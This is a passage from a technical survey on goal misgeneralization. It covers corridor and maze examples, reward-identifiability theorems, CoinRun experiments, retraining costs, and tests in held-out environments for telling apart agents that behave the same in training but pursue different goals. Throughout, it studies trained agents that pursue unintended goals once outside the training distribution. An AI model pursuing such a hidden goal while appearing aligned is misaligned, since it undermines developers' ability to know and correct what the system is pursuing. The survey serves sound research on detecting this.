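If the coin is instead in cell 1, behind the start, the coin-seeker has an occupancy of 1 on "left from cell 3" and 0.9 on "left from cell 2". The right-goer's occupancy is the same as before, apart from the coin's position. The two policies share no state-action pairs, so the absolute differences add up to 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 3.8, the highest possible value. The table also includes a training set in which the coin lies in cell 1 in one episode out of 100.

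| | Coin always in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 in 1% of episodes | Coin always in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance between trajectories | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sum of occupancy differences | 0 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Best discriminator, given a whole episode | 50% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Best discriminator, given one random state | 50% | 50.3% | 83.3% |
| Average reward the right-goer misses | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

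A discriminator that classifies one state at a time, as DIAYN's does, makes errors even in the last column. Each episode passes through three cells, and both policies start in the same cell, so the discriminator can do no better than chance on a third of the states.

The policies are the same in all three columns. Changing only the coin's position raises the score from the minimum to the maximum.

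### Seventy behaviors and one goal

A high diversity score can be just as misleading. In the 5 by 5 grid that Fu and colleagues use, a shortest path from the top left corner to the bottom right takes four steps right and four steps down in any order, so there are 8!/(4! · 4!) = 70 such paths. Seventy policies could share the goal of reaching a flag by a shortest path, wherever it stands, yet each take a different path when the flag is in the bottom right corner.

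In training, no two of these policies share a trajectory, so the total variation distance between any two is 1. A discriminator given whole paths always identifies the right policy, so each policy earns the maximum reward of log 70, or about 4.2. An archive whose descriptor records the path can hold all 70 policies, even though they have the same goal. A 10 by 10 grid would allow 48,620 behaviors with that same goal.

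Suppose 70 policies each take a different path to a flag, which is always in the bottom right corner during training. Each policy has a twin that takes the same path in training but goes to that corner even if the flag is elsewhere. An archive that keeps one policy per path could hold 70 policies that seek the flag, 70 that seek the corner, or any mixture, and its diversity score would be the same. If each choice between twins were random and independent, the archive would almost certainly contain both goals, but the training records wouldn't show which policies had which. The choices probably wouldn't be independent, because one learning algorithm would usually produce all the policies, and its biases could favor the same goal each time.

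### What optimal behavior reveals about reward

Instead of scoring diversity, a developer could try to infer a reward function from each policy's behavior and compare the results. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what this could achieve with unlimited data from one known environment. For each kind of data, they group together all reward functions that would produce the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

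Their results use three standard quantities. The value V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onward. Q*(s, a) is the largest total it can expect if it takes action a first. The advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

Suppose an observer knows an optimal policy in every state, and the policy takes every optimal action at least occasionally. The observer then knows exactly which actions are optimal under the true reward R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that another reward R₂ fits equally well if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

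E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. To construct such a reward, choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, give optimal actions the average reward that makes the two sides equal, and give the other actions anything less. The policy thus shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. This is possible in every environment except those with one state and two actions. It matters in practice because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

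When several actions are optimal and a policy always takes the same one, its behavior reveals even less, since an observer can't tell whether the other actions were equally good or worse. As an extreme case, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behavior.

### Why trajectories reveal less than the policy

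Developers who watch training see trajectories, and an optimal policy may never enter some states that it could easily reach. For example, suppose cell 1 of the corridor is now an exit that also ends the episode. The coin is in cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and there is no limit on steps. If only the coin gives reward, walking to it from cell 3 is worth 0.9, because the reward of 1 comes on the second step.

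A second reward function gives 1 for the coin and 0.95 for the exit. From cell 3, the exit is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the coin is worth 0.9, so an optimal agent still walks to the coin. From cell 2, the exit is worth 0.95 and the coin only 0.81, so an optimal agent would go left under the second reward but right under the first. As long as every episode starts in cell 3, the agent never enters cell 2 and the two rewards produce the same trajectories, although anyone who could see the whole policy would notice the difference.

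Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. The trajectories of an optimal policy that takes all optimal actions determine which actions are optimal in the states it visits. Elsewhere the reward can vary freely, as long as it doesn't make leaving the visited states worthwhile. For example, an exit worth 2 would draw the agent away from the coin unless the first step left carried a penalty of more than 0.9. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) formally defines a closely related set, the rewards that make a policy optimal in a chosen subset of states.

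### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes gives away more about its reward, provided that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β A*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β A*(s, b))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. Taking logarithms shows what the observer gains:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β (A*(s, a) − A*(s, b))

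The relative frequency of two actions therefore measures the difference in their values. In the corridor with the exit, let β be 10. If only the coin gives a reward, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729, and the agent steps right 85 percent of the time. If the exit also gives a reward of 0.95, stepping left is worth 0.855, and the agent steps right only 61 percent of the time. A strictly optimal agent would step right every time in both cases. The noisy agent also sometimes wanders into cell 2, where its actions reveal its preference for the exit.

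Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 in either of two equally likely outcomes could instead give 2 in one and 0 in the other. The second type of change also allows any reward for a transition that the environment's rules make impossible, such as a jump from cell 3 straight to cell 5.

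The same result holds for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Economists have long used an equivalent model of people's choices, as Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. Magnac and Thesmar published the corresponding result for the economists' model in 2002.

Cao and colleagues use a count to show how much ambiguity remains. If the reward depends only on the state and action, n states with k actions each require nk reward numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the original corridor, with 20 inputs and two actions, a complete noisy policy would supply 20 of the 40 numbers needed.

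This all assumes that the observer knows the form of the noise and the value of β. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for human demonstrators. They seem at least as doubtful for a trained network, because its randomness may have little to do with how much reward each mistake loses.

### Shaping and unreachable transitions

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

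R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, when the agent leaves. In the original corridor with the coin in cell 5, suppose Φ is 10 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else. The reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 rises from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for stepping onto the coin falls from 1 to 1 − 10 = −9. The discounted total for the walk was 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is still 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. Going back and forth between cells 3 and 4 gains nothing, because the step back has a reward of −10, which is discounted to −9 and cancels the 9.

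Shaping also leaves the advantages unchanged. In cell 4, taking the coin was worth 1 and stepping back was worth 0.81. After shaping, the values are −9 and −9.19, so the gap is still 0.19 and a noisy agent steps back by mistake just as often as before. Someone who read only the new rewards might conclude that the agent's goal is to avoid coins.

Different reward functions can express the same goal. The main problem this causes for a list of goals is duplication, since one goal could appear hundreds of times. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes that preserve each action's average reward. A developer comparing inferred rewards should therefore merge those that differ only in these ways.

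However, merging rewards that are equivalent in one environment can group together quite different motives. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a simple example, in which using the logarithm of a noisy policy's action probabilities as the reward produces that same policy. Under this reward every state has the same value, so no action leads to a better state than any other. Within a single environment, an agent that wants the coin is indistinguishable from one that just likes the actions it usually takes. Separating them requires an environment with different transition rules.

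The coin-seeker and the right-goer differ for another reason. One reward gives 1 for reaching the coin, and the other gives 1 for arriving in cell 5. When the coin is in cell 5, the two rewards are equal on every step. They differ on a step from cell 2 onto a coin in cell 1, which gets 1 under the coin reward and 0 under the other. The transition rules allow this step, but the coin never starts in cell 1, so the step is unreachable, meaning that no training episode can contain it.

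Skalse and colleagues prove that even a noisy agent's trajectories don't constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for continuous states and actions, where the reward can change on any set of events with probability zero under the observed policy. Noise would reveal the rewarded exit in cell 1, because an agent can enter cell 2 by mistake, but noise can't move the coin. Of the 40 reward numbers in the corridor, 32 concern inputs that never occur in training, so trajectories provide no information about them.

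More detailed feedback does not solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that even the exact total reward of every possible training episode does not determine the rewards for unreachable transitions. Economists remove the ambiguity from reward shaping by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, this action is replacing the engine, at a known cost. The method then recovers all the other rewards, but it needs the agent's action probabilities in every state, and trajectories don't supply them for states where the coin is in cell 1.

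### Where the argument stops

The zero-distance proof applies only to measures computed from training trajectories. It does not cover measures that record what policies do on supplied inputs, such as a coin in cell 1, or that compare two networks' weights or internal activity.

The theorems about reward support the idea of supplying states to the policy. Knowing a Boltzmann-rational policy in every state constrains the rewards of unreachable transitions, while knowing only its trajectories does not. But this assumes the policy is Boltzmann-rational for the same reward on unfamiliar inputs, which training doesn't guarantee. A network's outputs on such inputs might reflect a goal or might be haphazard.

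The proofs show that two policies can match in training and have different goals, but not how likely a learning algorithm is to produce such a pair. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly limit their theorem to the possibility of goal misgeneralization. They do not model the biases of training, which Langosco and colleagues expect to mostly determine the outcome. If an algorithm produced coin-seekers in 999 runs out of 1,000, a developer could reasonably ignore hidden differences for many purposes. But if half the runs produced right-goers, a training score of zero would be a poor reason to treat two agents as interchangeable. Measuring the proportion requires training many agents and testing them off-distribution.

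## How much goals vary among agents that train equally well

### Early results from CoinRun and mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on several games in which an unintended goal earned about as much reward as the intended one. They repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers from which a program derives its random choices, such as a network's starting weights. Within each game, the agents behaved consistently outside the training distribution. In CoinRun, for example, they generally ran past a coin that was not at the right-hand end of the level.

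A little variety in the coin's position changed this. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on sets of levels with the coin placed randomly in a chosen share of them. When that share was only 2 percent, at most 2 percent of the total reward was at stake, yet the agents missed the coin far less often. Larger shares helped more. The researchers also worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a misplaced coin did slightly better than that, so they did not ignore the coin completely.

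Variety helped less in a maze. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese's position during training varied within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

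One CoinRun experiment suggests that even a single network may not have a single goal. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The actor's behavior therefore fits the goal "go right", but the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall".

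Their last maze experiment separated color from shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 episodes, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. This looked like a stable preference for color.

### A thousand retrained maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the evidence for this preference was weaker than it seemed. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible in about half and the gem in only about a fifth, so the agent often couldn't see the line to choose it.

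The researchers built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 cells, with pure colors and no dead ends. This cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a GPU, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The agents in each group differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. A trained agent reached a goal in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves. On its way to one object, an agent crosses the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they counted a choice rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

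The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but navigated just as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, though others still went for the gem. A developer who had tested only with red lines would have concluded that this training reliably teaches agents to pursue a color.

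The explanation seems to be how the agent receives colors. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either one. An agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem. If the line is green, the agent sees both objects and may prefer the line. An agent that uses only the red grid should do the reverse. The original backgrounds contained unequal amounts of red and green, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results.

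To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the difference between the red-line and green-line tests mostly disappeared. The agents split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variance in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

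That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, which appears in only one grid, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which the researchers say they can't explain.

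For their largest group, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Other unusual agents had lost an ability. For example, one did worse than random moves when both lines were pure red, green or blue, which is weak evidence about its goal.

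In all these experiments, the goals were compatible with the same training. "Reach the yellow line" and "reach any yellow object" have the same optimal policies when the line is the only yellow object in the maze. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared the agents' success in training, not their exact routes. Their results show that equally capable agents can have different goals, but a trajectory-based score might still detect small differences between those agents in training.

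### Underspecification in other systems

The same pattern occurs beyond mazes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They argue that misleading shortcuts in the training data, a common explanation for failures in use, can't fully explain them, because two identically trained models should then fail in the same way.

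In one test, fifty image classifiers trained with different random seeds had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another test, models for detecting eye disease, also trained with different seeds, gave similarly reliable probabilities on four camera types from the training data, but two of the models differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in that data.

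McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found an even wider spread in language. They took one pretrained language model, BERT, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test examples. They also gave mostly the same answers, with any two models agreeing on 93.1 percent of these examples on average. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

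Pretraining adds its own variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and trained each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a related gender-bias score averaged 0.45 across pretraining seeds, with a spread of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

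Most of these systems only label images or text, so the results concern shortcuts more than goals. But reinforcement learning can be just as variable. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how much a policy's behavior depends on its reasoning under two reward functions, with three training runs for each. Under one reward, the measure ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across seeds. This range was wider than the difference between the two rewards, so either reward could have scored higher in a comparison based on one run of each.

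### The cost of listing goals by retraining

A developer could try to list goals by training many agents and testing each one off-distribution. The chance that n independent runs all miss a goal is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the fraction of runs that produce it. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The table shows the compute required if each run takes 40 GPU minutes, as in the small maze, or 30 GPU hours, as Langosco and colleagues report for their games.

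| How often the goal appears | Runs needed | Cost in the small maze | Cost in the original games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 | 19 GPU hours | 870 GPU hours |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 199 GPU hours | 8,970 GPU hours |
| 1 run in 512 | 1,533 | 1,022 GPU hours | 45,990 GPU hours |

The last figure is more than five years on a single GPU. It is only an illustration, because the rate of 1 in 512 comes from a single case, Agent-439. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 270 to 60,000. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found this agent by searching their results for anything unusual, which is much easier than finding a particular rare preference. If ten different goals each appeared in 1 run out of 512, a 95 percent chance of seeing all ten would take about 2,700 runs.

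Training agents is only part of the work, because an agent's goal stays hidden until someone gives it a choice that reveals it. Agent-439 would have looked ordinary if nobody had put a white gem and a yellow line in the same maze. How many test environments a developer needs is a separate question with a partly mathematical answer.

Retraining also finds only the goals that one training procedure tends to produce. D'Amour and colleagues say that changing seeds does not explore all the equally good solutions, and they treat the variation they find as a conservative indicator. A goal could fit the training levels perfectly and never appear because the algorithm's biases always favor another. This hardly matters to someone who will only ever use that algorithm, but it could matter a great deal after a change to the network or to an earlier stage of training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge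 that even a few dozen full training runs would be impractical for the largest AI models.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

Variation between agents would be less interesting if it were just noise. An agent that picks a gem over a line may have a goal, or it may have no settled response to a scene it has never seen. Brown and Young tested this by giving each of their maze agents hundreds of different choices and checking whether its choices were consistent with each other.

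The training mazes had 8 by 8 cells and contained one goal object with a fixed color and shape. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Twelve agents each trained on one goal, with goals drawn from three colors and four shapes. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze at some stage, bringing the total to 298.

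For the tests, the researchers added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 episodes, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They call an agent's preferences coherent if a single score per object can explain its choices:

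P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

This condition is demanding because 24 scores have to account for 276 probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses a cross over a ring three times as often as the reverse, and a ring over a diamond twice as often as the reverse. Under the rule, it must then choose the cross over the diamond six times as often as the reverse, or 86 percent of the time.

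Brown and Young fitted the scores with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. They calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of its object pairs, then used them to predict its choices in the rest. Leaving out pairs in which the agent's choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. If the agent's preference in each pair had been arbitrary and unrelated to its preferences in other pairs, the predictions would have been right about half the time.

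Coherence therefore strengthens the case that these agents have goals in the behavioral sense. The objects were placed randomly in random mazes, so an agent could consistently favor one only by navigating to it. The theorems about inferring reward from an agent's mistakes assume a similar rule for individual actions. This result makes that assumption a little more plausible for trained networks, at least for choices between objects.

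But a ranking can have a simple cause. An agent that always headed for the reddest patch on the screen would also have coherent preferences, without internally representing any outcome it favors. On average, objects also scored below the option of reaching nothing, which means the agents left most objects alone.

Langosco and colleagues had earlier applied their test, the comparison between agents and devices, to constructed paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking policy, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. This test requires a list of possible goals in advance, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow. The ranking test needs only a set of objects and a record of which ones the agent reaches.

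### Predicting preferences from training history

The rankings depended on more than the latest goal. Shape usually influenced the agents more than color, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

Earlier goals also persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. By contrast, when the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

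Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model of training, which they call latent policy gradients. It gives each object a value

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, w is a set of ten adjustable numbers, and S is a matrix that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The agent reaches a lone goal object with probability P = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training then adjusts w to increase

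J = P + τ h(P)

where h(P) measures how random the outcome is, and τ sets how much that counts. The derivative of J with respect to P is 1 − τv, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

In a simplified case, 1/τ is 2, every feature starts at zero, and all features learn equally fast without affecting one another. Each stage of training then raises the goal's color and shape by equal amounts until they add up to 2.

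| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the later training doesn't lower the value of blue or diamonds, so the old goal persists. In the third row, the red cross starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the 1 it still needs, and half of that goes to the value of red. All three agents end up valuing the red cross at 2, so they reach it equally often in their final training mazes, but they value a blue diamond at 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

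The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it predicted the agent's preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs, again without near-ties. The fit was almost as good when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77.28 percent, so earlier stages clearly matter. The order of the stages matters less, since a version without it reached 87.10 percent. All these figures include episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Without them, the full model's accuracy was 79.03 percent.

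Such a model could help someone list goals with much less computation than thousands of training runs would take. After being fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they can't say how much an agent's ranking would change on retraining. The model also predicts only one set of preferences for each training history, so it can't predict an outlier like Agent-439. They also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

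### Ties between equally rewarded policies

A recent experiment with a language model shows how little reward constrains behavior outside the training tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that could follow either of two policies, named Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labeled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each policy's responses begin with its name, so the researchers could tell which one the model was following.

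They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 examples drawn equally from the two policies, until it followed each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on only the questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. After this, the model acted as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five seeds, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labeled B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the drop did not come from forgetting the science. Training on label B instead made the model act as Bob.

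Alice and Bob behave differently on the training prompts, where one answers and the other refuses. Any measure based on the answers would separate them, so they aren't a hidden pair like the coin-seeker and the right-goer. The experiment shows that reward on one set of prompts can leave behavior on another set unconstrained. A policy that answered correctly under both labels would have earned as much as Alice in training, but the mixture didn't contain one.

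Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze what happens when policies do earn the same reward. Their mathematical model contains a fixed set of policies, and training changes only how often each is used. Policy i has an adjustable number θᵢ and a share

qᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θₖ) over all policies

Training by gradient ascent changes θᵢ at the rate qᵢ(rᵢ − R̄), where rᵢ is policy i's average reward and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The share of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero. Among policies tied for the highest reward, whichever starts with a larger share increases its lead.

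The proof of this second result uses uᵢ = exp(−θᵢ), which changes at the rate −(rᵢ − R̄)/Z. This rate is the same for two policies with equal rewards, so the difference between their u values stays constant. Their shares are inversely proportional to their u values, so the ratio of the shares does change. Suppose the coin-seeker starts with u = 1 and the right-goer with u = 1.5, alongside some worse policies. The coin-seeker's share is then 1.5 times the right-goer's. If training lowers both values by 0.75, to 0.25 and 0.75, the coin-seeker's share becomes three times the right-goer's. If the right-goer had started ahead, its lead would have grown in the same way.

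The growth requires worse policies to displace. If every policy earned the same reward from the start, rᵢ would equal R̄ and no share would change. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether one tied policy eventually takes over or the shares settle at a fixed ratio. In real training, the policies also change, and random sampling adds noise. Still, the model offers a plausible reason why a small difference in starting weights, or a preference left over from earlier training, could determine which of two goals an agent learns when both earn the same reward.

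## Telling goals apart in held-out environments

When two goals earn the same reward in training, the most direct way to learn which one an agent has acquired is to run it where the goals call for different behavior. A held-out environment is one that a developer keeps out of training and uses to compare policies. For a chosen set H of such environments, the distance between two policies is

D_H(π₁, π₂) = Σ w(E) · d_E(π₁, π₂), summed over every environment E in H

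Each environment E in H has a positive weight w(E), and the weights add up to 1. The term d_E measures how differently the two policies behave in E, and it is zero exactly when they behave identically there. No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when the policies behave identically in every environment in H.

Whoever chooses H has to guess which goals the agents might have. In the corridor, suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and d_E is the total variation distance between trajectories. If H has one environment for each of the other four coin positions, the coin-seeker and the right-goer differ in two of the four, so their distance is 0.5. If H contains only the environment with the coin in cell 4, their distance is 0, because the right-goer reaches the coin by going right. If H contains only the environment with the coin in cell 2, their distance is 1, but the distance between the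 coin-seeker and a policy that takes a coin in an adjacent cell and otherwise goes right is 0. No placement of a single coin would separate an agent that seeks coins from one that seeks anything yellow.

Choosing d_E involves a similar guess. If it compares trajectories, 70 policies that take different shortest paths to a flag count as different from one another in every environment. If it compares only which object or place an agent reaches first, the distance between those 70 policies is zero, and a policy that heads for the corner differs from them whenever the flag is not in the corner. Brown and Young recorded outcomes this way when they gave each agent 276 pairs of objects.

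### How many environments a comparison needs

Suppose a developer has 20 agents, and any two of them reach different outcomes in 5 percent of the environments that some generator produces. A given pair then agrees in all of m random environments with probability 0.95ᵐ. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair never disagrees is at most 190 × 0.95ᵐ. This falls to 5 percent at m = 161. A slightly looser bound gives a formula that is easier to use, for N agents, a disagreement rate p and an acceptable failure probability δ:

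m ≥ (1/p) · ln(N(N − 1) / 2δ)

For the 20 agents, the formula gives 165 environments, or 3,300 episodes, which is very little compared with training. The number of environments needed depends much more on the disagreement rate than on the number of agents. With 200 agents it would rise only to 258, but if each pair of the 20 agents disagreed in 0.1 percent of environments, it would rise to about 8,200.

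This assumes that the developer observes disagreement without noise. Suppose two agents have the same goal, but each goes to the wrong one of two objects by accident in 2 percent of episodes. With one episode per environment, they appear to disagree in about 4 percent of environments, which looks much like real disagreement in 5 percent. Over 165 environments, they are almost certain to appear to disagree at least once. Running each agent five times per environment and taking its more frequent choice cuts the chance of any false disagreement across the 165 environments to about 2.5 percent, but requires five times as many episodes.

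### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

Random environments are inefficient for telling goals apart when the goals rarely conflict. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) work out what an observer can learn by choosing the environments. They assume that the agent has one fixed reward function and behaves optimally in every environment. There are d states, and the agent receives a reward R(s) when it arrives at state s. An experiment consists of an environment and the agent's policy in it.

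Two reward functions are behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with those states. Amin and Singh prove that this happens exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Each reward function that isn't constant therefore has a standard form, in which the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1:

(R(s) − min R) / (max R − min R)

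Rescaling the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) to run from 0 to 1 gives the equivalent rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). No experiment can distinguish between equivalent rewards. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Since a constant reward fits any behavior, they require a method to identify the reward only when the true reward is not constant.

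Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity between non-equivalent rewards that the experiments so far have not separated. Better experiments can remove it. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to a location x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second location, y, may also carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. The first maze can't separate these explanations, but a second maze with different walls reveals that y is rewarding. In a third maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays wherever it ends up, collecting the reward on every step, this choice implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, as much as x.

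An observer who can set the transition rules freely can find the whole reward function in a short series of experiments. The first stage finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets one action keep the agent where it is and the other move it to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays in s when it could move to s′, then R(s) ≥ R(s′). One experiment tests all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer then repeats the procedure for the worst state.

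In the second stage, an agent that reaches the best or the worst state stays there forever. In every other state s, the agent can either stay and keep receiving R(s), or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it accepts, then

α · min R + (1 − α) · max R ≥ R(s)

If it declines, the inequality is reversed. The observer adjusts α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values with each experiment. The number of experiments needed for an error of at most ε grows in proportion to log(d/ε). With 100 states and an error of 0.01, the observer needs seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest, for a total of 21.

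### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Few observers can make an action carry an agent from one corner of a maze to the opposite one, and Amin and Singh call such power unrealistic. They therefore also consider an observer who has to choose from a fixed set of environments. Each observed policy π rules out some rewards, because a reward R fits only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

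Here P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is proportional to the long-run reward available from each state, apart from differences in when the first reward is counted. The inequality means that taking any other action for one step is never better than following the policy.

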